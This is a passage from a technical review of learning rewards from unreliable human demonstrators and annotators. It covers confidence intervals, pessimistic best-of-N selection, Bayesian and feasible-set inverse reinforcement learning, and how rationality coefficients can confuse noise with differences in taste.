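One prompt was a request for a review of a recent science-fiction film. Zephyr's answer had a slightly higher estimated reward than Dolly's, 0.494 against 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. Because this interval includes zero, Liu, Lu and Sun record a tie. For a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the estimates were 1.445 for Zephyr and −0.101 for Dolly, and the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, a clear win for Zephyr. With each tie counted as half a win, Zephyr's win rate over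 all the prompts was 50.4%, and it had only six more wins than losses.

A tie here means that the fitted reward cannot separate the answers, though a person may do so easily. For example, Dolly's film review praises Will Smith's performance as James Cameron, but also names Cameron as the film's producer. The interval covers the error from having a limited number of comparisons, about 17 per reward weight in the training set, but not the error from features that miss a factual mistake.

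The intervals may also have the wrong width. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two estimated rewards because the answers come from different chatbots. But both rewards use the same fitted weights, so an error in a weight affects both. The exact variance depends on the difference between the two answers' features. If the errors in the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the film-review interval would shrink from about ±1.16 to ±0.37. That comparison would still be a tie, but other ties could become wins or losses. Their alternative formula for dependent answers is an upper bound and makes the intervals even wider.

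### Pessimistic selection

Confidence intervals can also guide the choice between answers. In *best-of-N* sampling, a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the one with the highest estimated reward. This favours answers whose rewards the model happens to overestimate. The pessimistic version selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead. If one answer has an estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.8, and another has 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, their lower 95% bounds are −0.37 and 0.61, so the pessimistic version selects the second answer even though the first has the higher estimate.

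Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the expected shortfall from the best available answer shrinks as 1/√n and depends only on how well the data cover the best answers. To test the method, they generated 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts and scored the selected ones with a separate, stronger reward model.

| Answers to choose from | Score with highest estimate | Score with highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
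| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

They repeated the comparison with three other versions of best-of-N, each with an extra penalty. Pessimism helped in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of about 1%. They give no standard errors for these scores, and the comparisons share prompts and a reward model, so 17 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests.

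Both scores in the table fall by 50 between 40 answers and 128, which points to a larger problem, because choosing from more answers should help if the fitted reward is any good. Pessimism barely slows this decline, so most of the harmful errors are probably not the sampling errors that the intervals measure. A penalty for straying from the chatbot's usual answers helped far more. One version with this penalty and no pessimism scored 342 with 128 answers.

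### Keeping a posterior over rewards and noise

A fuller alternative replaces the maximum with a posterior over everything the joint fit estimates. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) did this 14 years before IRLEED. In its model, each demonstration has its own inverse temperature, drawn from a gamma distribution, and its own reward, drawn from a distribution common to all demonstrations. If that common distribution has no spread, all demonstrations have the same reward, as in the joint fit. The rewards are never negative and sum to 1 over the states, which separates the size of the reward from β.

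Their simplest algorithm estimates the posterior by guessing and weighting:

1. Draw the parameters of the two population distributions from a prior.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward and an inverse temperature from those distributions.
3. Solve for the optimal values under each reward, and use the Boltzmann rule to find the probability of the recorded actions.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all demonstrations to get the weight of the whole draw.
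5. Repeat many times, and average the draws in proportion to their weights.

The result covers how sharply each demonstrator chooses, what each one wants, and how similar their aims are, but it takes a lot of computation. When records are long, almost every draw from the prior makes them extremely improbable, so a few draws receive nearly all the weight. In their tests, this sampler converged slowly even on a chain of five states. They also considered the Boltzmann rule hard to justify, and proposed a second model with a prior on how far each policy falls short of optimal. This model needed fewer samples when data were plentiful.

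Another test used randomly generated environments and gave the learner one 50-step demonstration per task. As the number of tasks grew, the multitask model improved, while an earlier model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. The true rewards differed between tasks, so the test measures how much wrongly assuming a shared reward hurts performance. It doesn't show what a posterior adds when the reward is shared.

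The main argument against the Bayesian approach has long been the computation it requires, but this is changing. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, which keeps the Boltzmann likelihood and trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each action's optimal value, along with the correlations between these values. Like IQ-Learn, QVIRL uses the Bellman equation to convert values into rewards without solving an inner planning problem, but it uses the largest Q at the next state instead of the soft maximum. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal variable. Bajgar and colleagues report the first Bayesian IRL that learns from raw pixels, on two Atari games, and use the posterior to make policies cautious and to choose where the next demonstration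 should start.

QVIRL trains its posterior only on the states it receives, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding recordings from outside the expert's usual path, where uncertainty estimates matter most. QVIRL also uses one β for all the expert's choices, so extending it to many demonstrators would require a distribution over each β_i as well.

### Active teacher selection

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to ask for feedback part of the planning problem. In its example, a system recommends one of three conferences to a student each day. Each conference produces a different mix of three types of paper, and the system doesn't know these mixes or how useful each type is to the student. Instead of making a recommendation, it can spend the day asking one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors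 agree on how useful each type is, but their β values are 0, 0.01 and 50.

The system keeps a probability for every combination of usefulness scores and conference mixes. Before each step, it uses these probabilities to simulate possible futures, including the answers it might get and how it would act on them. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It can therefore ask a few questions, act, and ask more later. Barnett and colleagues' learner also chose among annotators, but it looked only one question ahead and had no reward to earn in the meantime.

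Across 20 such problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, active selection earned the most discounted reward and learned the usefulness scores most accurately. The main alternatives explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, fitted a single estimate, and acted on it from then on. Freedman and colleagues intend these to represent the usual way of training chatbots from feedback. But the alternatives could ask only the professor with β = 0.01, who picks the better of two options 52.5% of the time even when the gap is 10. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of keeping a belief from the benefit of access to a better professor.

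A second comparison isolates the effect of choosing whom to ask. Both versions keep a belief and decide when to ask, but one chooses which professor to ask and the other is assigned a professor at random. The version with random professors earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference.

In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a PCR test ($62). Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward during the trial because it paid for no tests, but couldn't identify the best vaccine.

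The system keeps a distribution over usefulness, but even here Freedman and colleagues use a point estimate for each β, which they compute in advance and then hold fixed. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error of these estimates was 0.061, which means a typical error of about 0.25, much larger than the smaller true value. They note that the system could also keep a distribution over β, but this would make the planning problem much larger. The exact belief updates already limit the method to small problems with a coarse grid of possible scores, and a neural reward would need an approximate posterior like QVIRL's.

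## When every demonstrator is suboptimal

Kim and colleagues argue that likelihood fitting leads to the wrong reward when nobody demonstrates the best behaviour. In the Boltzmann model, an action is probable only if its value compares well with the alternatives. To make the recorded actions probable, the learner therefore gives a high reward to whatever people often do, even if they all do it by mistake. Noise parameters can reduce the influence of some records, but the learner must still fit the reward to the rest. A posterior or a confidence interval would not reveal the error, because it describes only uncertainty within the model.

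### Temperatures fixed in advance

Their proof uses the two-action example mentioned earlier, with one demonstrator who picks the right action with probability 1 − δ and m who always pick the wrong one. The two rewards are never negative and sum to 1, so all that matters is the gap Δ, the right action's reward minus the wrong one's, which lies between −1 and 1. Before fitting the reward, the learner sets β_g for the good demonstrator and β_b for the others. If everyone makes the same number of choices, the log-likelihood per choice, summed over demonstrators, is

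(1 − δ) log σ(β_g Δ) + δ log σ(−β_g Δ) + m log σ(−β_b Δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Its slope is

β_g (1 − δ − σ(β_g Δ)) − m β_b σ(β_b Δ)

The first term, from the good demonstrator, is at most β_g, while the second, from the others, grows in proportion to m. The next table gives the fitted gap for a good demonstrator who errs 10% of the time, with β_g = 5 and β_b = 1.

| Always-wrong demonstrators (m) | Fitted gap Δ |
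|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 |
| 17 or more | −1 |

From m = 5, the fitted reward is higher for the wrong action, and from m = 17 that action gets all of the reward. A better search wouldn't help, because the log-likelihood is concave in Δ, so any local maximum is global. Raising β_g to 50 only moves the tie from m = 4 to m = 40. Kim and colleagues show that a large enough m reverses the ranking however small δ is.

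They give a similar example for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two take the second-best action 95% of the time and the best one otherwise, and a fourth always takes the worst. The data consist of three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. Two of these comparisons favour demonstrators who mostly take the second-best action, so the fit gives that action all the reward. This failure is easier to repair, because one extra comparison between the best demonstrator and either of the middling ones is enough to put the best action first.

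### Does estimating β help?

The proof fixes the temperatures, so it doesn't cover the case where the learner estimates β, as in Beliaev and Pedarsani's work. The example below is a new calculation for that case, not a result from either paper. It has one good demonstrator, who errs 10% of the time, and one who is always wrong, with no bias terms and β ≥ 0. Each entry is the average log-likelihood per choice, maximized over β.

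| | Right action ranked first | Wrong action ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrator | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Always-wrong demonstrator | −0.693 | 0 |
| Total | −1.018 | −0.693 |

As in the earlier example with free β, the model treats one of the two people as choosing at random under each ranking. The wrong ranking has the higher log-likelihood, −0.69 against −1.02, because a very large β then perfectly predicts the choices of the person who is always wrong.

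A consistently wrong record can outweigh a good one even if it is shorter. With the weights calculated earlier, 0.693 per choice for the consistently wrong demonstrator and 0.368 for the good one, 54 wrong choices outweigh 100 choices by the good demonstrator. An upper limit on β doesn't help, because at any limit a perfectly consistent record is still easier to fit than one with errors.

With signed β, the two rankings tie at −0.325 because of the sign ambiguity described earlier. Assuming that β is positive on average, or using a normal prior with a positive mean, breaks the tie in favour of the more consistent demonstrator, who is wrong here, so someone has to specify which demonstrator to trust.

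### Low accuracy is not the obstacle

Estimating each person's reliability works much better when people make many decisions and their errors are independent. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers a crowd in which a few workers are always right and the rest guess between two labels. With 10,000 workers, 40 of them experts, a majority vote is wrong about a third of the time. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd size, the accuracy of majority voting falls toward that of a coin flip as the crowd grows. The likelihood-based method of Dawid and Skene still has an accuracy guarantee, given enough tasks. The experts can be identified from the pattern of agreement, because two experts agree on every task while two guessers agree on only about half.

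*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that a learner can identify the reliability of several sources without knowing any true answers, even if every source is right less often than a random guesser. The proof assumes that each source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. It also requires at least three possible answers, because with two, reversing every answer would explain the data equally well.

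The joint fit fails in the two-action example because of a consistent mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a single expert. Assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the learned reward, but if the expert's behaviour fits a nearby reward instead of the true one, the estimate has a bias that no number of demonstrations can remove.

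### Declared bounds in place of a noise model

Kim and colleagues propose to drop the behaviour model. Somebody declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward that respects all the declarations. The result is a *feasible reward set*. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each demonstrator's occupancy d_k from the recordings.
2. Declare a bound ε_k for each demonstrator. This is the most by which their occupancy-weighted average reward may fall short of the best possible.
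3. For each demonstrator, keep the rewards r for which r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every occupancy d that some policy could achieve.
4. Intersect these sets, so that only rewards compatible with everybody remain.
5. Select one reward from the intersection.

Each inequality in step 3 is linear in r, but there is one for every policy, and a grid of 400 cells with five actions has 5⁴⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Linear-programming duality makes the problem manageable. The learner adds an unknown v(s) for each state and requires

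v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next state)

for every state and action, which ensures that v is at least as large as the best achievable value. It then requires, for each demonstrator,

(1 − γ) × (average v at the starting states) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

All the demonstrators share one v, so the grid needs only 2,400 unknowns (2,000 rewards and 400 values). As before, the rewards are never negative and sum to 1.

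These constraints are the same whether a demonstrator falls short through noise, habit or ignorance, and no number of other demonstrators can override the constraint from one. Suppose that in the two-action problem the good demonstrator has a declared bound of 0.1 and the others have a bound of 1. If Δ is negative, the good demonstrator falls short by 0.9 × |Δ|, so Δ must be at least −0.11. The bound of 1 doesn't rule out any value of Δ. The feasible set therefore runs from Δ = −0.11 to Δ = 1 however many wrong demonstrators there are, whereas the likelihood fit goes to −1.

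However, only the declarations distinguish good from bad. If someone swaps them by mistake, the set runs from −1 to 0.1.

### Starting from an optimal expert

Work on feasible sets before this proposal usually relied on an optimal expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one demonstrator known to be optimal and add less skilled ones whose suboptimality has known bounds. Their example is a racing team that records professional drivers along with test drivers and young talents.

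In this setting, the optimal expert's behaviour shows which actions are best, but not how bad the others are, since a reward that makes them slightly worse explains the same behaviour as one that makes them disastrous. The weaker drivers supply this information. Suppose a test driver takes a different line through a corner, and the team knows that this driver's total discounted reward is never more than ξ below the expert's. This limits how bad the line can be. If the two drivers differ in only that choice, the reward gap between the two actions is at most ξ.

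Poiani and colleagues show that each extra demonstrator adds linear limits of this kind, which tighten as the demonstrator spends more time on actions that the expert avoids. A demonstrator who copies the expert adds nothing, and neither does one with a very loose bound. The most useful demonstrator acts differently from the expert but performs almost as well. Extra demonstrators also require more data, because the learner has to estimate every demonstrator's policy, and this takes more samples if some of them spread their choices over many actions.

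This resembles the earlier finding that mistakes reveal the size of a reward gap when β is known. But a mistake in the Boltzmann model gives an estimate of the gap, while a declared bound gives only an upper limit. Without an optimal expert, the bounds also have to establish which action is best, which is much harder.

### What more demonstrators add

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the intersection. It removes at least one exactly when some remaining reward would make the newcomer fall short by more than their declared bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition:

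new ε < (share of time the newcomer spends in new state-action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited)

Suppose earlier demonstrators visited 50 state-action pairs. A reward of 1/50 for each of these pairs and zero for all others makes every earlier demonstrator optimal. A newcomer who spends 20% of their time in other pairs loses 20% of 1/50, or 0.004, under this reward, so a bound below 0.004 on the newcomer's loss rules the reward out.

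Two theorems then bound how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both measure how far the true best policy falls short of optimal under a reward, which could be called the reward's mismatch. Both also assume that the declarations are true, meaning that they don't exclude any reward the learner is looking for.

The first theorem applies when some demonstrator, or some weighted mixture of demonstrators, is close to the best policy. The mismatch is then at most the distance between the mixture's occupancy and the best policy's (the sum of the absolute differences) plus the mixture's average bound. For the good demonstrator in the two-action problem, the distance is 0.2 and the bound is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a mismatch of at most 0.3, while the actual maximum is 0.11.

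The second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. A reward is misleading if, under it, some policy beats the true best policy by more than δ. If the true best policy beats demonstrator k by at least ε_k − δ under this reward, then k is more than ε_k below the maximum under this reward, and k's constraint removes it. If every misleading reward is removed this way by some demonstrator's constraint, no remaining reward has a mismatch above δ. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any positive δ, a finite number of demonstrators is enough to remove them all, provided that a suitable demonstrator exists for each misleading reward. Nobody can check the condition from recordings, because it depends on the unknown best policy.

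The condition, described as sufficient coverage, requires more than having some demonstrator show each correct action. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and makes a single choice, where the right action is worth 0.5 and the wrong one 0. One demonstrator is right only in the first room and the other only in the second. The best policy earns 0.5 on average and each demonstrator earns 0.25, so the tightest valid bound on each one's shortfall is 0.25. If the values of the right and wrong actions are swapped in both rooms, each demonstrator is still right in exactly one room and still falls short by 0.25. The swapped reward therefore satisfies both constraints, even though the demonstrators together showed every action that was right under the original reward.

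A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is always in the feasible set. If every declared bound ε_k is above zero, the set also contains every reward close enough to that constant one, including rewards that slightly prefer the wrong actions. The mismatch can therefore be zero only if at least one demonstrator has a declared bound of zero, except in trivial problems where no reward could make the best policy look bad. In the two-action problem, the largest mismatch is at least the smallest declared bound.

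A small mismatch under the learned reward can also lead to a large loss under the true reward. When Δ = −0.11, the mismatch is only 0.11, but a planner that maximises the learned reward takes the wrong action every time.

### Selecting a reward from the set

A planner still needs one reward, for the reasons given earlier, so the last step matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues select the reward that maximises

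r · (average demonstrator occupancy − baseline occupancy)

where the baseline is a policy that somebody knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They suggest uniformly random behaviour if there is no natural candidate. This rule avoids constant rewards, under which the demonstrators and the baseline would do equally well.

In the paper's two-action example, the rule with a uniform baseline picks the wrong action. With one good and one always-wrong demonstrator, the right action makes up 45% of the average record, compared with 50% for the baseline. The objective is then −0.05 × Δ, which is largest at the bottom of the feasible range, Δ = −0.11. Each additional always-wrong demonstrator makes the coefficient more negative. So although the constraints prevent the majority from overriding the good demonstrator, the selection rule still follows the majority within the feasible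 range. The rule assumes that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators on average, which isn't true of random choice here. But the learner may not know whether the demonstrators beat random choice. With a baseline that always takes the wrong action, the rule would select Δ = 1.

Comparisons are a safer source of information. If somebody knows that demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by at least some margin, the learner can add the linear constraint

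r · (d_i − d_j) ≥ margin

In the two-action problem, this difference is 0.9 × Δ when i is the good demonstrator and j a wrong one. A single comparison with any positive margin therefore removes every reward that prefers the wrong action, so the selection rule can no longer make a mistake. Margins also add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.2, every remaining reward separates the best policy from the worst by at least 0.3.

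Kim and colleagues propose another constraint to keep the learned reward from sending a planner into unexplored territory. Any action that no demonstrator took must be worse than the best available action by some positive amount. This constraint has no effect in the two-action example, because people took both actions.

Another option is to average over the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing ways of using a feasible set into three groups. Best-case methods take any reward from the set, with no guarantee that it is the true one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. This policy can be too cautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods plan with the set's mean reward, or *centroid*. In the two-action problem, the midpoint of the range from −0.11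 to 1 is 0.44, so averaging would select the right action without a baseline or a comparison.

The average of a set of rewards, or centroid, depends on how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting every reward between −1 and 1 equally makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before there is any data. They construct weights without this bias and derive simple formulas for the centroid. For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the actions the expert takes in the states they visit and 0 for the other actions in those states. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, it is log π(a | s).

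These formulas apply to one demonstrator who follows the assumed model, and they give more reward to whatever the demonstrator does more often. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where the direction keys worked in reverse, planning with the centroid largely replayed the expert's key presses. Applying the formulas to pooled data from people who are usually wrong would repeat the error that Kim and colleagues object to. The average gives the right answer in the two-action problem because of the declared bounds that define the set.

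### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested declared bounds against maximum-entropy IRL in two settings. The first is a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each carry the agent from one cell to another. Demonstrators ignore portals they don't know and otherwise take the best route. In one version, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so the 20th demonstrator is optimal. In the other, each of the 20 demonstrators knows only one portal. Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps. The table gives the mismatch of the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, where lower is better.

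| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Narrow specialists | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Among the specialists, one person uses each portal and the other 19 walk past it. The likelihood fit follows the 19 and hardly improves as people join, while the mismatch under declared bounds falls by almost 90%.

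The second setting is a language-model task with five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator can use one tool and writes the placeholder "unknown" wherever another is needed. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, then measured how often it preferred a fully correct answer to one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward would have a win rate of 0.5 on this test. Averaged over training sets with one to five demonstrators, the win rate was 0.702 with declared bounds and 0.323 with maximum entropy. With declared bounds, it rose from 0.637 for one demonstrator to 0.752 for five.

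The two methods had different information in this test. The baseline for the selection rule was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, so the declared-bounds method started with the information that the most common error was bad. With five demonstrators, the correct tool appears in 20% of the places where it is needed, and "unknown" appears in the other 80%. If the baseline had been a uniform choice among the five tools and "unknown", at 17% each, the selection rule by itself would have favoured "unknown".

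Frequency doesn't fully explain maximum entropy's low score of 0.323 either. If the wrong names in the test came only from the five real tools, as the description suggests, no demonstrator had made the errors being tested. A likelihood fit should score a tool that people use 20% of the time above one they never use in that place. Something else, perhaps in how the network trained or generalised, must have contributed to the low score.

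The mismatch scores on the grid show that the best policy does well under the learned reward, but not that planning with this reward would produce that policy, since even a constant reward would have a perfect mismatch of 0.

### Two replies

Neither experiment tested the joint fit. The maximum-entropy baseline used β = 1 for everyone and had no bias terms, so the experiments don't measure what IRLEED's estimated reliability could achieve. Fixing β at 1 may also have handicapped the baseline. Normally this doesn't matter, because the learner can scale up the reward instead. Here the rewards had to sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, which limits how consistently the model can predict that people will choose the better action. If two actions differed only in their immediate reward, the model would predict that people choose the one worth 0.01 more only 50.2% of the time. A larger β might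 have fitted these highly consistent demonstrators better.

Learning a separate β for each person might not have helped. A specialist who walks past a portal does so every time, and the two-action calculation shows how the joint fit treats consistent mistakes. The specialists are also equally skilled overall, so one β per person can't represent where each one is right. Modeling expertise as varying by state, as ILEED does, suits this problem better in principle, but ILEED doesn't learn a reward. Comparing estimated reliability, bias terms and declared bounds on the same specialists would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

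The other reply is that the alternative needs bounds that people rarely know. The bounds are hard even to express, because ε_k is in units where all the rewards sum to 1. A supervisor may know that an operator fails one time in five, but converting this to a value of ε_k requires knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data, which requires an independent way to recognise good performance. Their experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, even in the grid where one person knew one portal and another knew all 20, so they don't show what accurate individual bounds would add.

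If the bounds are too loose, the set includes many misleading rewards along with the true one. If they are too tight, the set excludes the true reward, and the learner may not detect the error as long as other rewards remain.

### Learning from good steps by poor demonstrators

The experiments by Pan and colleagues show that a learner can estimate expertise even when every demonstrator performs poorly, if its model describes their mistakes well. In the harder of the two tests described earlier, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps came from the fully trained policy.

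The method first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose two people supply equally many steps, and 15% of the first person's steps and 5% of the second's are good. A good step then comes from the first person with probability 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%, and a bad step with probability 85 / (85 + 95), or 47%. The classifier's predictions therefore contain information about quality, even though nobody has labelled the steps as good or bad. The method then alternates between scoring the steps and re-estimating each person's share of good ones. Next, it trains a policy in the simulator with the scores as a reward, correcting the scores during training. The demonstrators must differ in skill, because equal shares of good steps would make the predictions uninformative about quality.

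The next table gives the returns in the harder test, next to those of a method that trained only on the truly good steps.

| Task | ILEED | Learned expertise and simulator | Good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

ILEED, which treats mistakes as random, did badly on all four tasks. It also had no access to the simulator, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the better model of mistakes. The first round's estimates of the share of good steps were too high (15% to 25% for the six demonstrators on the ant task, instead of 5% to 15%), but they ranked the demonstrators correctly. Later rounds removed most of the bad steps accepted in the first.

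The method needs some outside information, though much less than a bound for each demonstrator. An expert has to judge which policy is the good one, and a single judgement worked about as well as five. The learner also needs a rough estimate of the share of all steps that are good, which Pan and colleagues set to the true average of 10%. On the ant task, a setting of 5% gave almost the same return, 5,888, but 15% reduced it to 3,663 and 20% to 1,757, so a user who is unsure is safer guessing low.

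## Bias and disagreement mistaken for noise

The joint fit assumes that everyone pursues the same reward, so it can explain someone who often departs from the others only by a low β. But that person may want something different, or may make the same mistake every time. IRLEED's bias terms allow for such differences, although the likelihood cannot determine which part of the reward is shared.

### Two groups with different tastes

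Suppose 70 annotators prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. Both groups feel equally strongly, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 at β = 1. Short answers then win 65% of all comparisons, so a pooled fit gives them an advantage of 0.63. This is a fair summary of the divided population, in which the average advantage for short answers is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

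A joint fit with β_i ≥ 0 gives short answers a reward advantage of 2 and the 70 people a β of 1. The other 30 get a β of 0, which treats their choices as random, so they have no influence on the reward. If β can be negative, the 30 get a β of −1, and the learner reverses their choices and counts them as further evidence for short answers. This signed fit reproduces everyone's choice rates exactly, but so would a model with two opposite rewards. No test of fit can therefore distinguish a minority with opposite tastes from a group of saboteurs.

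Most groups agree about something. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2, but the majority gives brevity a weight of 1 and the minority gives it −1. In half of the comparisons the options differ only in accuracy, and in the other half only in length. With the majority's β fixed at 1 and unlimited data, the joint fit gives accuracy a weight of 2.24, brevity a weight of 0.61, and the minority a β of 0.60.

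| Choice | Majority: actual | Majority: fitted | Minority: actual | Minority: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate over inaccurate | 88% | 90% | 88% | 79% |
| Short over long | 73% | 65% | 27% | 59% |

The minority's low β comes only from the questions about length, but it also reduces their influence on the accuracy weight, even though they judge accuracy as well as anyone. A pooled fit gives weights of 2 and 0.37, close to the population's averages of 2 and 0.4, so estimating reliability moves the reward towards the majority's tastes. This time the error is detectable, because someone who is merely noisy picks the option with the higher reward at least half the time on every kind of question, and the minority picks short answers only 27% of the time.

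When no parameter values describe the data correctly, maximum likelihood converges to the values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual behaviour, meaning the smallest average loss in log-probability. That average depends on which questions people answer, so their fitted reliability does too. In the example, the same minority's β would be 0.95 if only 10% of the comparisons were about length, and 0 if 90% were.

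Several methods from 2026 rely on the same assumption. Huang and colleagues note that annotators disagree most on controversial or subjective topics, but their method still estimates one true preference for each comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight below one half reverses the annotator's answer, and the method depends on most comparisons being reliable. A consistent minority could therefore have its answers discounted or reversed.

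*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) presents a method for learning minority preferences, yet the method gives less weight to a minority annotation the more it conflicts with a global reward model, on the grounds that large disagreements are more likely to be errors. This is reasonable if cultural differences are mostly slight, but it gives the least weight to the strongest differences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data, going back to 2015, which found that disagreement can come from ambiguity, interpretation and differing values as well as from error.

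### What a rationality coefficient measures

The PRISM data provide a real case, because Liu, Lu and Sun fitted one reward to everyone and let β depend on personal traits. Each coefficient is a difference in β from a baseline group. These are some of the values they report:

| Trait | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
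| Somewhat familiar with chatbots | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they use chatbots directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

If someone in the baseline age group has β = 1, an otherwise identical person aged 55 to 64 has β = 1.283. When the fitted rewards of two answers differ by 1, the first person picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time and the second 78%.

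Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a larger coefficient as higher rationality. On this reading, older annotators are more careful judges of qualities that everybody values. The coefficients for familiarity with chatbots fit this interpretation well, since people who know the technology may be better at judging its answers.

The same number could also arise because older annotators' tastes are closer to the fitted reward. A group with different tastes would get a lower coefficient however carefully it judged. Differences in taste also make the coefficients for marital status and location easier to explain. If β mainly measured how well people read and compare answers, fluency in English should matter more than never having married, but the coefficient for fluency is only 0.009. These traits overlap, so this is only a hint.

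Third, older people may feel more strongly, which would have the same effect on choices as a higher β. How the comparisons were built may also contribute. Liu, Lu and Sun derived them from ratings and treated the higher-rated answer as preferred, so a one-point difference counts as much as a fifty-point one. People who give most answers similar ratings may therefore look less reliable.

The narrow intervals don't help us choose between these readings, because they cover only sampling error and each reading predicts the same coefficient. They may also be too narrow. At β = 1, each comparison provides at most 0.44 units of Fisher information about β. Even if all 42,306 comparisons came from people aged 55 to 64 and had the most informative reward gap, the interval would be about ±0.014, more than twice the reported width. The reported intervals are plausible only if most fitted β values are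 far below 1.

Economists have argued for years about the same problem in models of consumer choice. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose accept that some people choose more randomly than others, but call it misguided to try to separate this from differences in taste. A higher β raises all of a person's fitted weights together, and so does caring more about everything. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) examine such correlations between weights, which can have sources other than variation in scale. Davis, Burton and Kragt also warn that a model which includes both kinds of variation may not identify them.

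Some evidence on reliability doesn't depend on a shared reward. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people contradicted themselves when they rated similar prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how often they did so in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. If the same holds for PRISM, its coefficients are more likely to reflect what raters prefer than how carefully they rate. But rating harm is a different task, and Ghafouri and colleagues could not rule out small effects, such as a rise from 73% to 78%.

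### Systematic errors

People who want the same thing can still make the same mistake repeatedly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much a fitted β helps in that case. In grids whose coloured cells had different rewards, simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or chose when to stop a moving robot.

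To estimate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback for each reward. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The joint fit has no such calibration phase, so its β depends on a reward estimated from the same data.

When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse for very noisy people, but did little harm when the true β was higher than 1. Under the true reward, the probability of choosing an option worth 2 less than the best one is at most 14% at β = 1, but at most 0.005% at β = 5. A learner that overestimates β therefore treats a slip as strong evidence against the true reward.

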